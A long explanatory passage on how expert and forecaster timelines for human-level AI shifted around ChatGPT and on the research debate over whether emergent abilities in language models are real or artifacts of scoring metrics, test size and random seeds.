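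*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. This bias would make the forecast dates in each survey too early, but it would affect the difference between two surveys only if it grew. It could have grown, because by late 2023 researchers excited by ChatGPT had more reason to answer a questionnaire about the future of AI. The response rate stayed nearly constant, which is mild evidence against a large effect.

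### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

In all three surveys, researchers expected full automation of labour more than sixty years after HLMI, even though occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts assigned the two questions to respondents at random, so the gap comes from the questions rather than the respondents.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. Before estimating full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" and desk work when they read "task".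 Others may have imagined employers replacing their staff, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

The answers about AI researchers make it hard to treat either date as a considered judgment. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. Yet the combined forecast for HLMI, which by definition includes AI research, reached 25% in the early 2030s. The respondents thus gave a lower chance to AI soon doing the job they knew best than to AI soon doing everything.

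The forecasts for individual tasks have a similar problem. The combined 2023 forecast gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. Yet it gave machines even odds of surpassing people at every task by about 2047.

These contradictions cast more doubt on the dates than on the change between them. If a question consistently produces answers that are too early or too late, the error affects both the 2022 and 2023 results and largely cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. The finding that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner is therefore much more reliable than the finding that they expected it in 2047.

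### How wording and arithmetic shift a date

AI Impacts asked each timing question in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions measure points on the same probability curve, but in 2023 the first gave a 50% date 17 years away and the second gave one 34 years away.

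The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight. AI Impacts would have reported 2040 if it had used only fixed probabilities, and 2057 if it had used only fixed dates. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change that followed ChatGPT. But the wording does not explain the change, because the team used the same mixture in 2022, and even the more cautious half in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the combined 37 years of the previous summer.

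The team then turns each person's three answers into a full curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analyst makes choices both in this step and later, when combining everyone's curves. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Two numbers usually cannot match three answers exactly, so the fitted curve may differ from the person's answers. The curve also eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

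The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. The simplest gamma curve assumes the same chance of arrival in every year that it has not yet happened, so that

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where P(t) is the probability of arrival within t years and T is a constant fitted to the person's answers. Suppose someone gives full automation a 20% chance within 50 years. On this curve, the chance reaches 50% after 155 years. If the same person later raises the 20% to 30%, the 50% date falls to 97 years away. A modest change of opinion about the next half-century has moved the headline by 58 years, and the person was never asked about anything beyond year 50.

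Much of the 48-year fall in the forecast for full automation could have arisen this way. In 2022 the combined date was 142 years away, far outside the range that half of the respondents had considered. Grace and colleagues did find a statistically significant change among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and named their own 50% year, so it is fairly certain that the forecast moved earlier, but not by how much.

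AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging the probabilities for each year, so a respondent who expects full automation in a thousand years lowers the average probability for centuries. In 2016, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, but the combined forecast was about 120 years.

### Forecasters outside the field

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, has more than a thousand forecasts on when AGI will arrive. It defines AGI by four conditions, including general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours reports that the typical forecast in 2020 was about 50 years away, or around 2070. By December 2024, the forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Their forecast had moved nearly forty years earlier, compared with thirteen for the researchers, although the Metaculus shift took place over a longer period.

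80,000 Hours thinks the definition is too strict in one way and too lax in another. It includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system that could do most remote work might not qualify. But it doesn't require a system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system that did qualify might still be unable to do most remote jobs. People who forecast AGI in their spare time are also likely to be more interested in AI than other people are.

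Superforecasters, people with a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments, were much more cautious. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and specialists made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The 33 superforecasters who answered a question using Metaculus's definition of AGI gave a median 25% chance that it would arrive by 2048. The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out.

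In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, while the specialists gave it 16%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these answers with results from a model that the research group Epoch built to estimate when AI developers will have enough computing power to train such a system. The model gave a 53% chance by 2070 with the superforecasters' predictions as inputs, and 65% with the specialists' predictions.

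The superforecasters may have had good reasons to reject the model, which assumes that enough computing power will produce general intelligence. If so, their caution was more about that assumption than about how fast computing would grow. Emergent abilities were supposed to support the assumption, so a forecaster persuaded by them could have changed their timeline a lot without changing any prediction about chips or spending. 80,000 Hours adds that the superforecasters' predictions about training compute had already proved wrong.

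In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. They had expected it considerably later in their 2022 forecasts, and that change is evidence of a shift. The difference between their 28% by 2030 and the tournament's 25% by 2048 can't be read as the effect of ChatGPT, because the two groups were different people and Samotsvety's members were more inclined to take AI seriously from the start.

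### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. At least one forecast had not moved earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054.

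The corresponding date in 2023 was about 2050. The answers may have been combined differently in the two surveys, so the figures do not prove that researchers became more cautious. They do suggest that researchers' expectations about the hardest intellectual work barely changed during two years of chatbots. Yet Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the month the survey came out, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

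### What moved before ChatGPT

Some forecasts had fallen before ChatGPT was released. Metaculus's dates for AGI dropped in the spring of 2022, after the announcements of PaLM, the image generator DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. This drop was part of the longer fall from 2070 to 2031.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a similar revision in August 2022. Two years earlier she had estimated when transformative AI would become affordable by comparing the computation needed to train it with that of the human brain, and her median date was about 2050. She moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. One reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI, since a system that could automate AI research might be enough to bring about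 the rest of the transformation. Another was that deep learning had kept improving with scale and she had seen no major counterexample.

Cotra's ten-year change is nearly as large as the thirteen-year change in the AI Impacts forecast, and it came in the same summer that AI Impacts was collecting answers that averaged 2060. So by the middle of 2022, people who regularly forecast AI had already shortened their timelines, while most researchers had not. Both groups could have read about GPT-3's arithmetic or PaLM's results. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT drew most researchers' attention to a trend that a smaller group had been watching for some time. It is also possible that the smaller group was readier to believe in AGI, and that the others were right to wait for stronger evidence.

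The summer 2022 survey is the closest thing to a test of how emergence alone affected forecasts. The results that Wei and colleagues gathered were mostly public by then, although their paper naming "emergent abilities" came out only that June, as the survey opened. If jumps on benchmarks had been enough to change researchers' minds, the forecast date should have moved noticeably between 2016 and 2022, but it moved by only a year. Few respondents had probably studied those benchmarks, however, so the small change doesn't necessarily mean that the jumps were unconvincing.

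### What the respondents' other answers suggest

Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys shows how far the forecast dates moved, but not why. 80,000 Hours infers that researchers "were just as surprised as everyone else" by ChatGPT and language models. That is plausible, but several other things happened between the surveys, in what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months". Grace and colleagues list the launches of GPT-4, Bard, Bing's chatbot and Anthropic's Claude, two widely publicised open statements about AI risk, and the first moves towards regulation in several countries. The surveys cannot show how much each event contributed to the change.

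Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but they did not change their minds about how abruptly the world would change afterwards. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over research and makes technology advance more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave the argument for it about even odds of being right. The median chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI stayed at 20%. These answers help to rule out the explanation that forecasts moved because researchers had come to expect sudden change of every kind.

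Researchers already felt that progress was speeding up before ChatGPT arrived. In 2016, 65% of respondents said that their area had advanced faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and most respondents said the same in 2023. Because this sense of acceleration already existed when the forecast stood at 2061, it cannot by itself explain why the forecast later moved to 2047.

Some questions in the 2023 survey were more closely related to emergence and hallucination. Of the respondents, 69% thought it likely or very likely that some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would frequently behave in ways that surprise people, and 81% that some would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

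Researchers could evidently expect capable AI fairly soon without expecting it to become predictable or truthful about its own choices first. But AI Impacts had not asked these questions before ChatGPT, so nobody can say whether the answers had changed. A false explanation of a system's own choices is also only one kind of false statement. To find out whether emergence or hallucination changed anyone's forecast, a researcher would have to ask the same people repeatedly, or show some of them examples of either before asking for a forecast.

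Samotsvety published its update, with earlier dates, in January 2023. This was two months before GPT-4 and before the public release of Bard or Bing's chatbot, so none of those products can have caused the change. ChatGPT could have, as could anything else the group had noticed since its previous forecast in 2022.

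## 2023: the argument that emergence comes from the choice of metric

If abilities appear suddenly and without warning, forecasters have to allow for the next language model being very different from the last. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), three researchers at Stanford University, gave a reason to doubt that abilities appear this way. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, released on 28 April 2023, twelve days after *60 Minutes* told viewers about AI systems with unexpected skills, they argued that the jumps in published graphs came mainly from how researchers had scored the models.

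Rylan Schaeffer, then a Stanford graduate student, got the idea at a lecture on emergent abilities, where he noticed that many of the examples relied on a few particular scoring rules, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). Wei and colleagues and the organizers of BIG-bench had already suspected that metrics played a part. The Stanford group expressed this suspicion as a formula, derived predictions from it and tested them. In December 2023 the NeurIPS conference, which had received 13,300 submissions, gave the group's paper one of two awards for outstanding work in its main track (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023).

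The three researchers used "emergent ability" to mean a sharp and unpredictable change in a model's output on a specific task as the model grows, rather than any ability that smaller models lack.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that the average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N increases, for example as

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

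where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability p that the model gives to the correct token is e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls towards zero.

Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long. Exact match requires every token to be right, so the model's average score is about

p^L

A gentler metric is token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its average is about

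L(1 − p)

which is slightly too low, because it counts only replacements. For an answer of ten tokens, the two formulas give:

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |

At each step, the chance of a correct token rises by 0.2 and the number of wrong tokens falls by two. The exact-match score rises by less than 3 percentage points at the first step and by 32 at the second. To a researcher who plots only exact match, the ability will seem to appear suddenly in the third model, because the first two can hardly do the task.

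The first formula assumes that the tokens are independent, meaning that getting one right doesn't affect the chance of getting the next one right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that this is false, but found that the formula still produced curves resembling the published ones. The assumption matters more when errors cluster. If a model with p = 0.9 gets either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, its exact-match score is 90% instead of 35%, so the metric doesn't distort its per-token accuracy.

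Longer answers also raise the model size at which the ability seems to appear. If the loss follows the power law above, increasing L moves the exact-match curve towards larger models without changing its shape on the usual logarithmic axis. The same set of models may then cover most of the rise for short answers but only the flat beginning for long ones, as happened with GPT-3's addition scores.

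Even a one-token answer shows the effect slightly. In an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Brando Miranda said he found it fascinating that accuracy is an exponential function of the loss even for a single token. But in the example above, one-token accuracy would rise from 50% to 70% to 90%, without a sudden jump.

OpenAI had used nearly the same relation to predict GPT-4's programming scores. According to Stanford HAI, an OpenAI researcher tweeted after the Stanford paper came out that the company had made similar observations.

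### Tests too small to detect rare successes

A second cause is the size of the test. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly has a 90% chance of getting none right on a test of 100 questions. If it gets one right, its score is 1%, ten times its true rate. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test, and compare it to estimating a coin's chance of heads. After two tosses, the only possible estimates are 0, a half and 1.

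Exact match makes the problem worse because it pushes weak models' scores close to zero. The model in the first row of the table is expected to answer only about one question in a thousand correctly, but a few dozen questions are enough to show that it gets about half the tokens right. On a small test, several models can therefore all score zero even though one answers correctly ten times as often as another. A third cause, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, is that developers train few very large models, so the graph has few points where the score is rising.

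### Multiple-choice grading and the Brier score

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. The usual scoring rule gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and four successively larger models assign the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60. Their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The entire change in score comes between the second and third models, whose probabilities differ by only 0.02.

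The Brier score removes this threshold. Glenn Brier published it in 1950 to judge weather forecasts that give probabilities. For two options, Schaeffer and colleagues take the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so a lower score is better. The four models score 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16, with no sudden change when the probability passes 0.5.

A threshold on each question makes the average grade on a whole test jump only if the model passes it on many questions at about the same size. That can happen if the smaller models give all the options nearly equal probabilities, because a slight shift towards the right answers will then change many grades at once. If the model passed the threshold on different questions at widely different sizes, its average grade would rise gradually.

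### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

The group first tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt, and scored the same outputs by both metrics. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped under exact match but improved smoothly under token edit distance.

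They then generated more problems to measure accuracy more precisely, and found that every model did better than chance on both tasks, including models that had seemed unable to do them. As predicted, each extra digit in the answer reduced exact match by a roughly constant factor and increased edit distance by a roughly constant amount. This is the most persuasive part of the test, because the formula predicts how the two metrics should differ.

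Four models are few for judging whether a curve is smooth. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, and the missing version between them, with 13 billion, is where Wei and colleagues had placed the threshold for three-digit addition. OpenAI did publish scores for that version. GPT-3's score on two-digit addition rose from 12% at 6.7 billion parameters to 56% at 13 billion. If the formula held with a single power law, the negative logarithm of the score would fall by the same proportion every time the model doubled in size. It fell by 31% between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, more than two doublings, and by 72% over the next doubling. The scores therefore bend more sharply than a single power law allows, though some other smooth curve may fit, and Schaeffer and colleagues said that their argument did not require a power law.

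Edit distance is also an odd measure of whether a model can add, because it counts wrong digits and ignores how far off they make the answer. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) defends partial credit by pointing out that 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34, but edit distance scores 978 as highly as 376. A model can also get the first digit right by rough estimation, without knowing how to carry. The smooth curve shows that smaller models were improving at something, though perhaps not at the procedure people mean by addition.

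### Sorting BIG-bench results by metric

Other companies did not let outsiders query their models, so for the second test the group analyzed published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under any reasonable metric, while an artifact of scoring should appear under only some. To find possible jumps, they used an "emergence score" from the BIG-bench paper, which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. The score is high when most of the improvement comes in one step.

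Of 39 metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. Because a high emergence score only suggests emergence, the paper also checked the cases that Jason Wei had labeled by hand in his list of 137 abilities. Those cases used four metrics, and more than 92% used either multiple-choice grade or exact string match.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If most of its results use them, most jumps would appear under them even if the jumps were real. The next test avoids this problem by comparing metrics on the same task. The BIG-bench outputs of Google's LaMDA models were available for rescoring. When the group used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had seemed emergent under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared.

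Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that some jumps persisted under metrics that give partial credit. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, are themselves sharp. BLEU compares runs of up to four words in the answer with runs in a reference text and multiplies the results. A three-word answer contains no four-word run, so it can score zero even when it matches the reference perfectly. In simulations, scores on both metrics fall substantially when the error rate per token rises only from 5% to 10%. This weakens the earlier evidence considerably, but the appendix has no such simulation for BLEURT, another partial-credit metric under which Wei and colleagues had seen jumps.

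The group also suggested that a few combinations of task, metric and model family might look emergent by chance, because BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, but its own figures multiply to 88,000. A researcher who looks only for striking graphs could still find some among that many.

### Producing emergence on purpose

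In the third test, the group tried the reverse, creating sudden abilities by changing only the scoring. It used networks that process images because nobody seemed to have reported sudden abilities in them.

They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard collection of small photographs. As the networks grew, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. They then defined a new metric, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

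Two other experiments required several correct answers at once. One used transformers, the type of network behind language models, to identify handwritten characters, and the other used an older kind of network to identify handwritten digits. In both, accuracy on single images rose steadily as the networks grew, but the share of groups in which every image was identified correctly stayed flat and then rose sharply, like an emergent ability. Miranda described this to AIhub as an "interventional experiment", because the researchers changed one thing and watched the jump appear.

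These results show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying progress is smooth, but only the arithmetic and LaMDA results are evidence that a metric created particular jumps in language models.

### How much the argument explains

The claim weakened between the paper's two versions. The preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The conference version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allows that other abilities may really appear abruptly. Both versions state that language models might still have emergent abilities. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* notes that the researchers did not test in-context learning, one of the most important candidates for an emergent ability.

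Models that improve smoothly per token can still differ greatly in what they are good for. In the example with ten tokens, a model that is right 35% of the time may be useful to someone who can check its answers, while one that is right 0.1% of the time is useless. Miranda pointed out that schools give partial credit to a student who forgets to carry a one, and Wei replied that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that only one kind of metric is correct. They told Vice, in *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers*, that baseball players could be rated by how far they hit the ball on average or by whether that average exceeds 325 feet. They said "both metrics are valid", although the second makes the best players look like a different species.

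They also knew of no research on whether human judgment has thresholds of this kind. This matters for explaining the reaction to ChatGPT because, if people sort chatbots into those worth using and those not, steady technical progress could still feel sudden to them.

Forecasters can use this argument to predict a larger model's exact-match score. They can measure how often small models get each token right, extrapolate that rate to the larger model and convert it into a score. In a LessWrong discussion that shares the paper's title, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, one reader applied this to dangerous abilities. An AI may be harmless when it can design 90% of a pathogen but dangerous when it can design all of it, so measuring partial success could give warning in time.

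But the Stanford group chose its smooth metrics after the jumps were known, and did not forecast the scores of untested models. Many tasks also have no obvious equivalent of counting wrong digits, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). Reasoning often requires a long series of correct steps, and people may not know how to divide a problem into steps until they have solved it. Researchers could then predict the loss of a model with ten times the compute very accurately and still not know which new problems it will solve. In its slides *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), the ReFORM Reading Group similarly questions whether the abilities people value depend smoothly on the probability of each token.

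### What the press made of it

Stanford's article dropped the question mark from the paper's title and gave the number of BIG-bench metrics as 29 instead of 39. Under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", it told readers not to worry about stumbling onto AGI. Schaeffer was more careful, saying that AGI might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

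Even that claim goes beyond his evidence, since nobody has a smooth measure of progress towards AGI comparable to edit distance in arithmetic. The claim is also about whether AGI can be seen coming, not when it will arrive. AGI could be foreseeable and still be close if the underlying abilities are improving quickly. Accepting the Stanford argument may narrow a forecaster's range of dates, but it gives no reason to move that range later.

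Futurism went much further, presenting the paper as an argument that the "glimmers" of AGI in current systems were an illusion. The article applied this argument to Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 showed sparks of AGI, although the Stanford group had not tested GPT-4 and Microsoft's case did not depend on sudden jumps. It also treated comparing large models with small ones as a flaw in the research, but studying the effect of size requires that comparison.

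Vice described an emergent ability as one that a model "ostensibly was not designed to possess", and gave the Bengali story from *60 Minutes* as an example. The question in that story was what Google had trained a model to do, and changing the metric could not answer it. The researchers may have encouraged such broad readings by telling Vice in an email that they had found "no giant leap of capability". CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research center at Georgetown University, finds confusion over the term among journalists, researchers and members of Congress.

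Other coverage was more accurate. The Decoder repeated the group's warning that language models might still have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine wrote that "no one is disputing" that large models can complete tasks smaller ones cannot, including tasks nobody trained them to do. But Quanta also described GPT-3 as suddenly able to add at 13 billion parameters, when it still got most three-digit sums wrong at that size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the dispute as being only about whether the abilities appear suddenly.

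The paper had been public for almost six months when, in October 2023, researchers gave AI Impacts forecasts with much earlier dates. The survey did not ask whether they had read the paper. If many had, they evidently did not think smoother progress would be slower.

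## 2023 to 2026: tests of whether emergence is real

Jason Wei answered the argument about metrics on his website in 2023. He argued that people often need an exactly correct answer. He also wrote that it would be very significant, and would change his mind, if researchers could measure a smooth substitute metric in small models and use it to predict when a larger one would start to answer correctly. He had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this. The smooth loss curves in his group's 2022 paper had not made such predictions possible.

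Some critics attributed the jumps to the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis, so Wei redrew one graph on a linear scale, and the jump between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters was still there. Others expected a smooth curve if developers trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei thought this might be true, but that researchers still couldn't predict the rise from the flat part of the curve. On a few tasks, scores fell over several model sizes before rising sharply, as they did on the hindsight neglect task with GPT-4. He doubted that any change of metric would make those cases look predictable.

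Most of the evidence on both sides came from models that companies had built for other purposes. In the more informative experiments since then, researchers trained many models themselves and controlled what differed between them.

### Thresholds in pre-training loss

Size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam because it had trained on more and better text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore compared models by their pre-training loss. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. For three of the models, they saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and gave each copy 12 tests.

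Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, the similar Chinese exam C-Eval, the school math problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems.

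To check whether the metric caused this pattern, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams by the probability the model gave the correct option. That measure has no built-in threshold, and it also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss was about 2.2. The Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used to smooth out LaMDA's jumps, did improve earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. Suppose it puts all its probability on one of four options at random. Its squared errors across the four options add up to 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. If it gives every option 25% instead, the total is always 0.75. The score halves because the model is no longer confident without reason. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could have happened the same way.

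This is probably the best evidence that some thresholds are more than a product of scoring, but it is limited. The four tests are two pairs of similar tests, so the agreement between their thresholds is less surprising. Du and colleagues did not try a continuous metric on the math problems, where exact-match scoring could still explain the flat part of the curve. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Scores also climbed gradually rather than jumping once the loss had passed the threshold.

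The result only partly helps forecasters. Developers can predict a model's loss well, so once they know the threshold for an ability, they can estimate when a model will reach it. But they learn the threshold only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues warned that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

### Training the same network hundreds of times

A training run starts from random parameters and takes the training text in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Because large models are expensive to train, a typical scaling graph shows one run at each size, and readers have to assume that another seed would have given a similar result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

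Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while others had mostly failed, despite having the same design and the same kind of training data. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks got larger.

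This can produce a jump. Suppose failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 95%. If 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average score rises from 32% to 59%. But the most common score goes from 5% to 95%, and a researcher who trains one network at each size may well get those two results. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed gave a nearly straight line across sizes and another gave a sudden jump.

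The two clusters remained when the group scored each addition by a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token in the answer, so they did not come from exact matching.

Training a large language model 80 times would have cost too much, so for a more realistic test the group took a finished model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They made 80 such copies and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not give a valid answer. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all 80 performed at about chance or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level at 10%. The clusters also appeared in the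 loss on MMLU answers, but the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak.

In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules of grammar. Most six-layer networks applied the correct rule to every new sentence and some applied the wrong rule to every one, so the group's average accuracy would not match that of any single network.

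On this account, both sides of the dispute were partly right. The jump is real for a particular network, which either has the ability or lacks it, but the chance of acquiring the ability can change gradually with size. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change across the whole population, where networks below a minimum size never learned to add longer numbers, but a few networks at that size did very well. Most runs succeeded only well above this minimum, so a researcher with a single run at each size would probably overestimate it.

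Luck might also explain some of the curves that fall before they rise. In the counting task, average accuracy sometimes dropped as networks grew because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

These results come from small networks and a partly rebuilt model, and on MMLU the copies differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format. Full training runs may vary less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, cites experiments by van der Wal and colleagues in which most runs gained abilities at similar stages of training, although a few differed a lot.

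### One general skill or many separate abilities

At a 2024 conference, Sheng Lu and colleagues argued that most apparent cases of emergence come from in-context learning, helped by the model's memory and its knowledge of language. In Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's summary of the argument (*Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025), larger models become predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and instruction tuning makes them better at following its instructions. If so, the dozens of entries on Wei's list are mostly the same skill measured by different tests.

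There is some independent evidence that other abilities depend on in-context learning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a study by Elhady and colleagues of models trained further in a new language. An abrupt change of language could destroy nearly all of a model's in-context learning within 2,000 training steps. The model still learned the language, but without in-context learning it did not gain the abilities researchers expected.

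The argument makes a long list of emergent abilities less impressive and less likely to contain many unrelated surprises. Its bearing on AGI is less clear, because a single ability to learn new tasks from a few examples is closer to most definitions of general intelligence than a hundred narrow abilities would be. The argument also leaves open how in-context learning arises and whether it arises suddenly.

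Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined the effect of training models on material that resembles a test. Such training can raise a model's score even if the material doesn't include the test's own questions. Models differ in how much of this training they have had, as well as in size. When the researchers gave every model the same amount of it before testing, the sudden improvements largely vanished, including some that the choice of metric could not explain.

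This fits the experiment with Qwen2.5, where more MMLU examples had much the same effect as a larger model. It also complicates the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found. Their models all trained on the same text, so unequal exposure to exam questions cannot explain the differences between them. But if that text had contained more exam questions, scores might have started to climb at a higher loss. The threshold therefore seems to depend on both the model and its training data, which would explain why so many of the model sizes listed in 2022 soon proved too high.

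### Forecasting the scores of larger models

Finetuning, which means training a model further on examples of a task, can make an ability appear in smaller models, and researchers can use this to predict when it will emerge in larger ones. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues finetuned models that performed at chance when only prompted. The more examples they used, the weaker the model in which the ability first appeared. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back towards zero examples to estimate how capable a model would have to be to do the task without finetuning.

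They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the jump, so they could check their predictions. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This partly meets Wei's challenge, since the forecasts used only models from before the jump.

Four times is a small increase in scale, though. Even at its best, the method would have covered only part of the increase from GPT-3 to PaLM. It also requires a test and a supply of examples. A developer could use it to check for a dangerous ability they suspect the next model might have, but it gives no warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

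Scores on multiple-choice exams are hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer, who had led the 2023 paper on metrics, and a larger group attributed this to the fact that a score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 5% and the most tempting wrong answer 4%, with the rest spread over other words. Its answer is marked correct. A larger model that gives the correct answer 10% and the tempting one 12% is marked wrong, even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability. The probability of the correct option rises fairly regularly with compute, but the probabilities of particular wrong options fluctuate.

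A smoother metric such as the Brier score does not remove this problem, because it also depends on how the model divides its probability among the options. A score can therefore be hard to predict even when nothing about the model changes suddenly.

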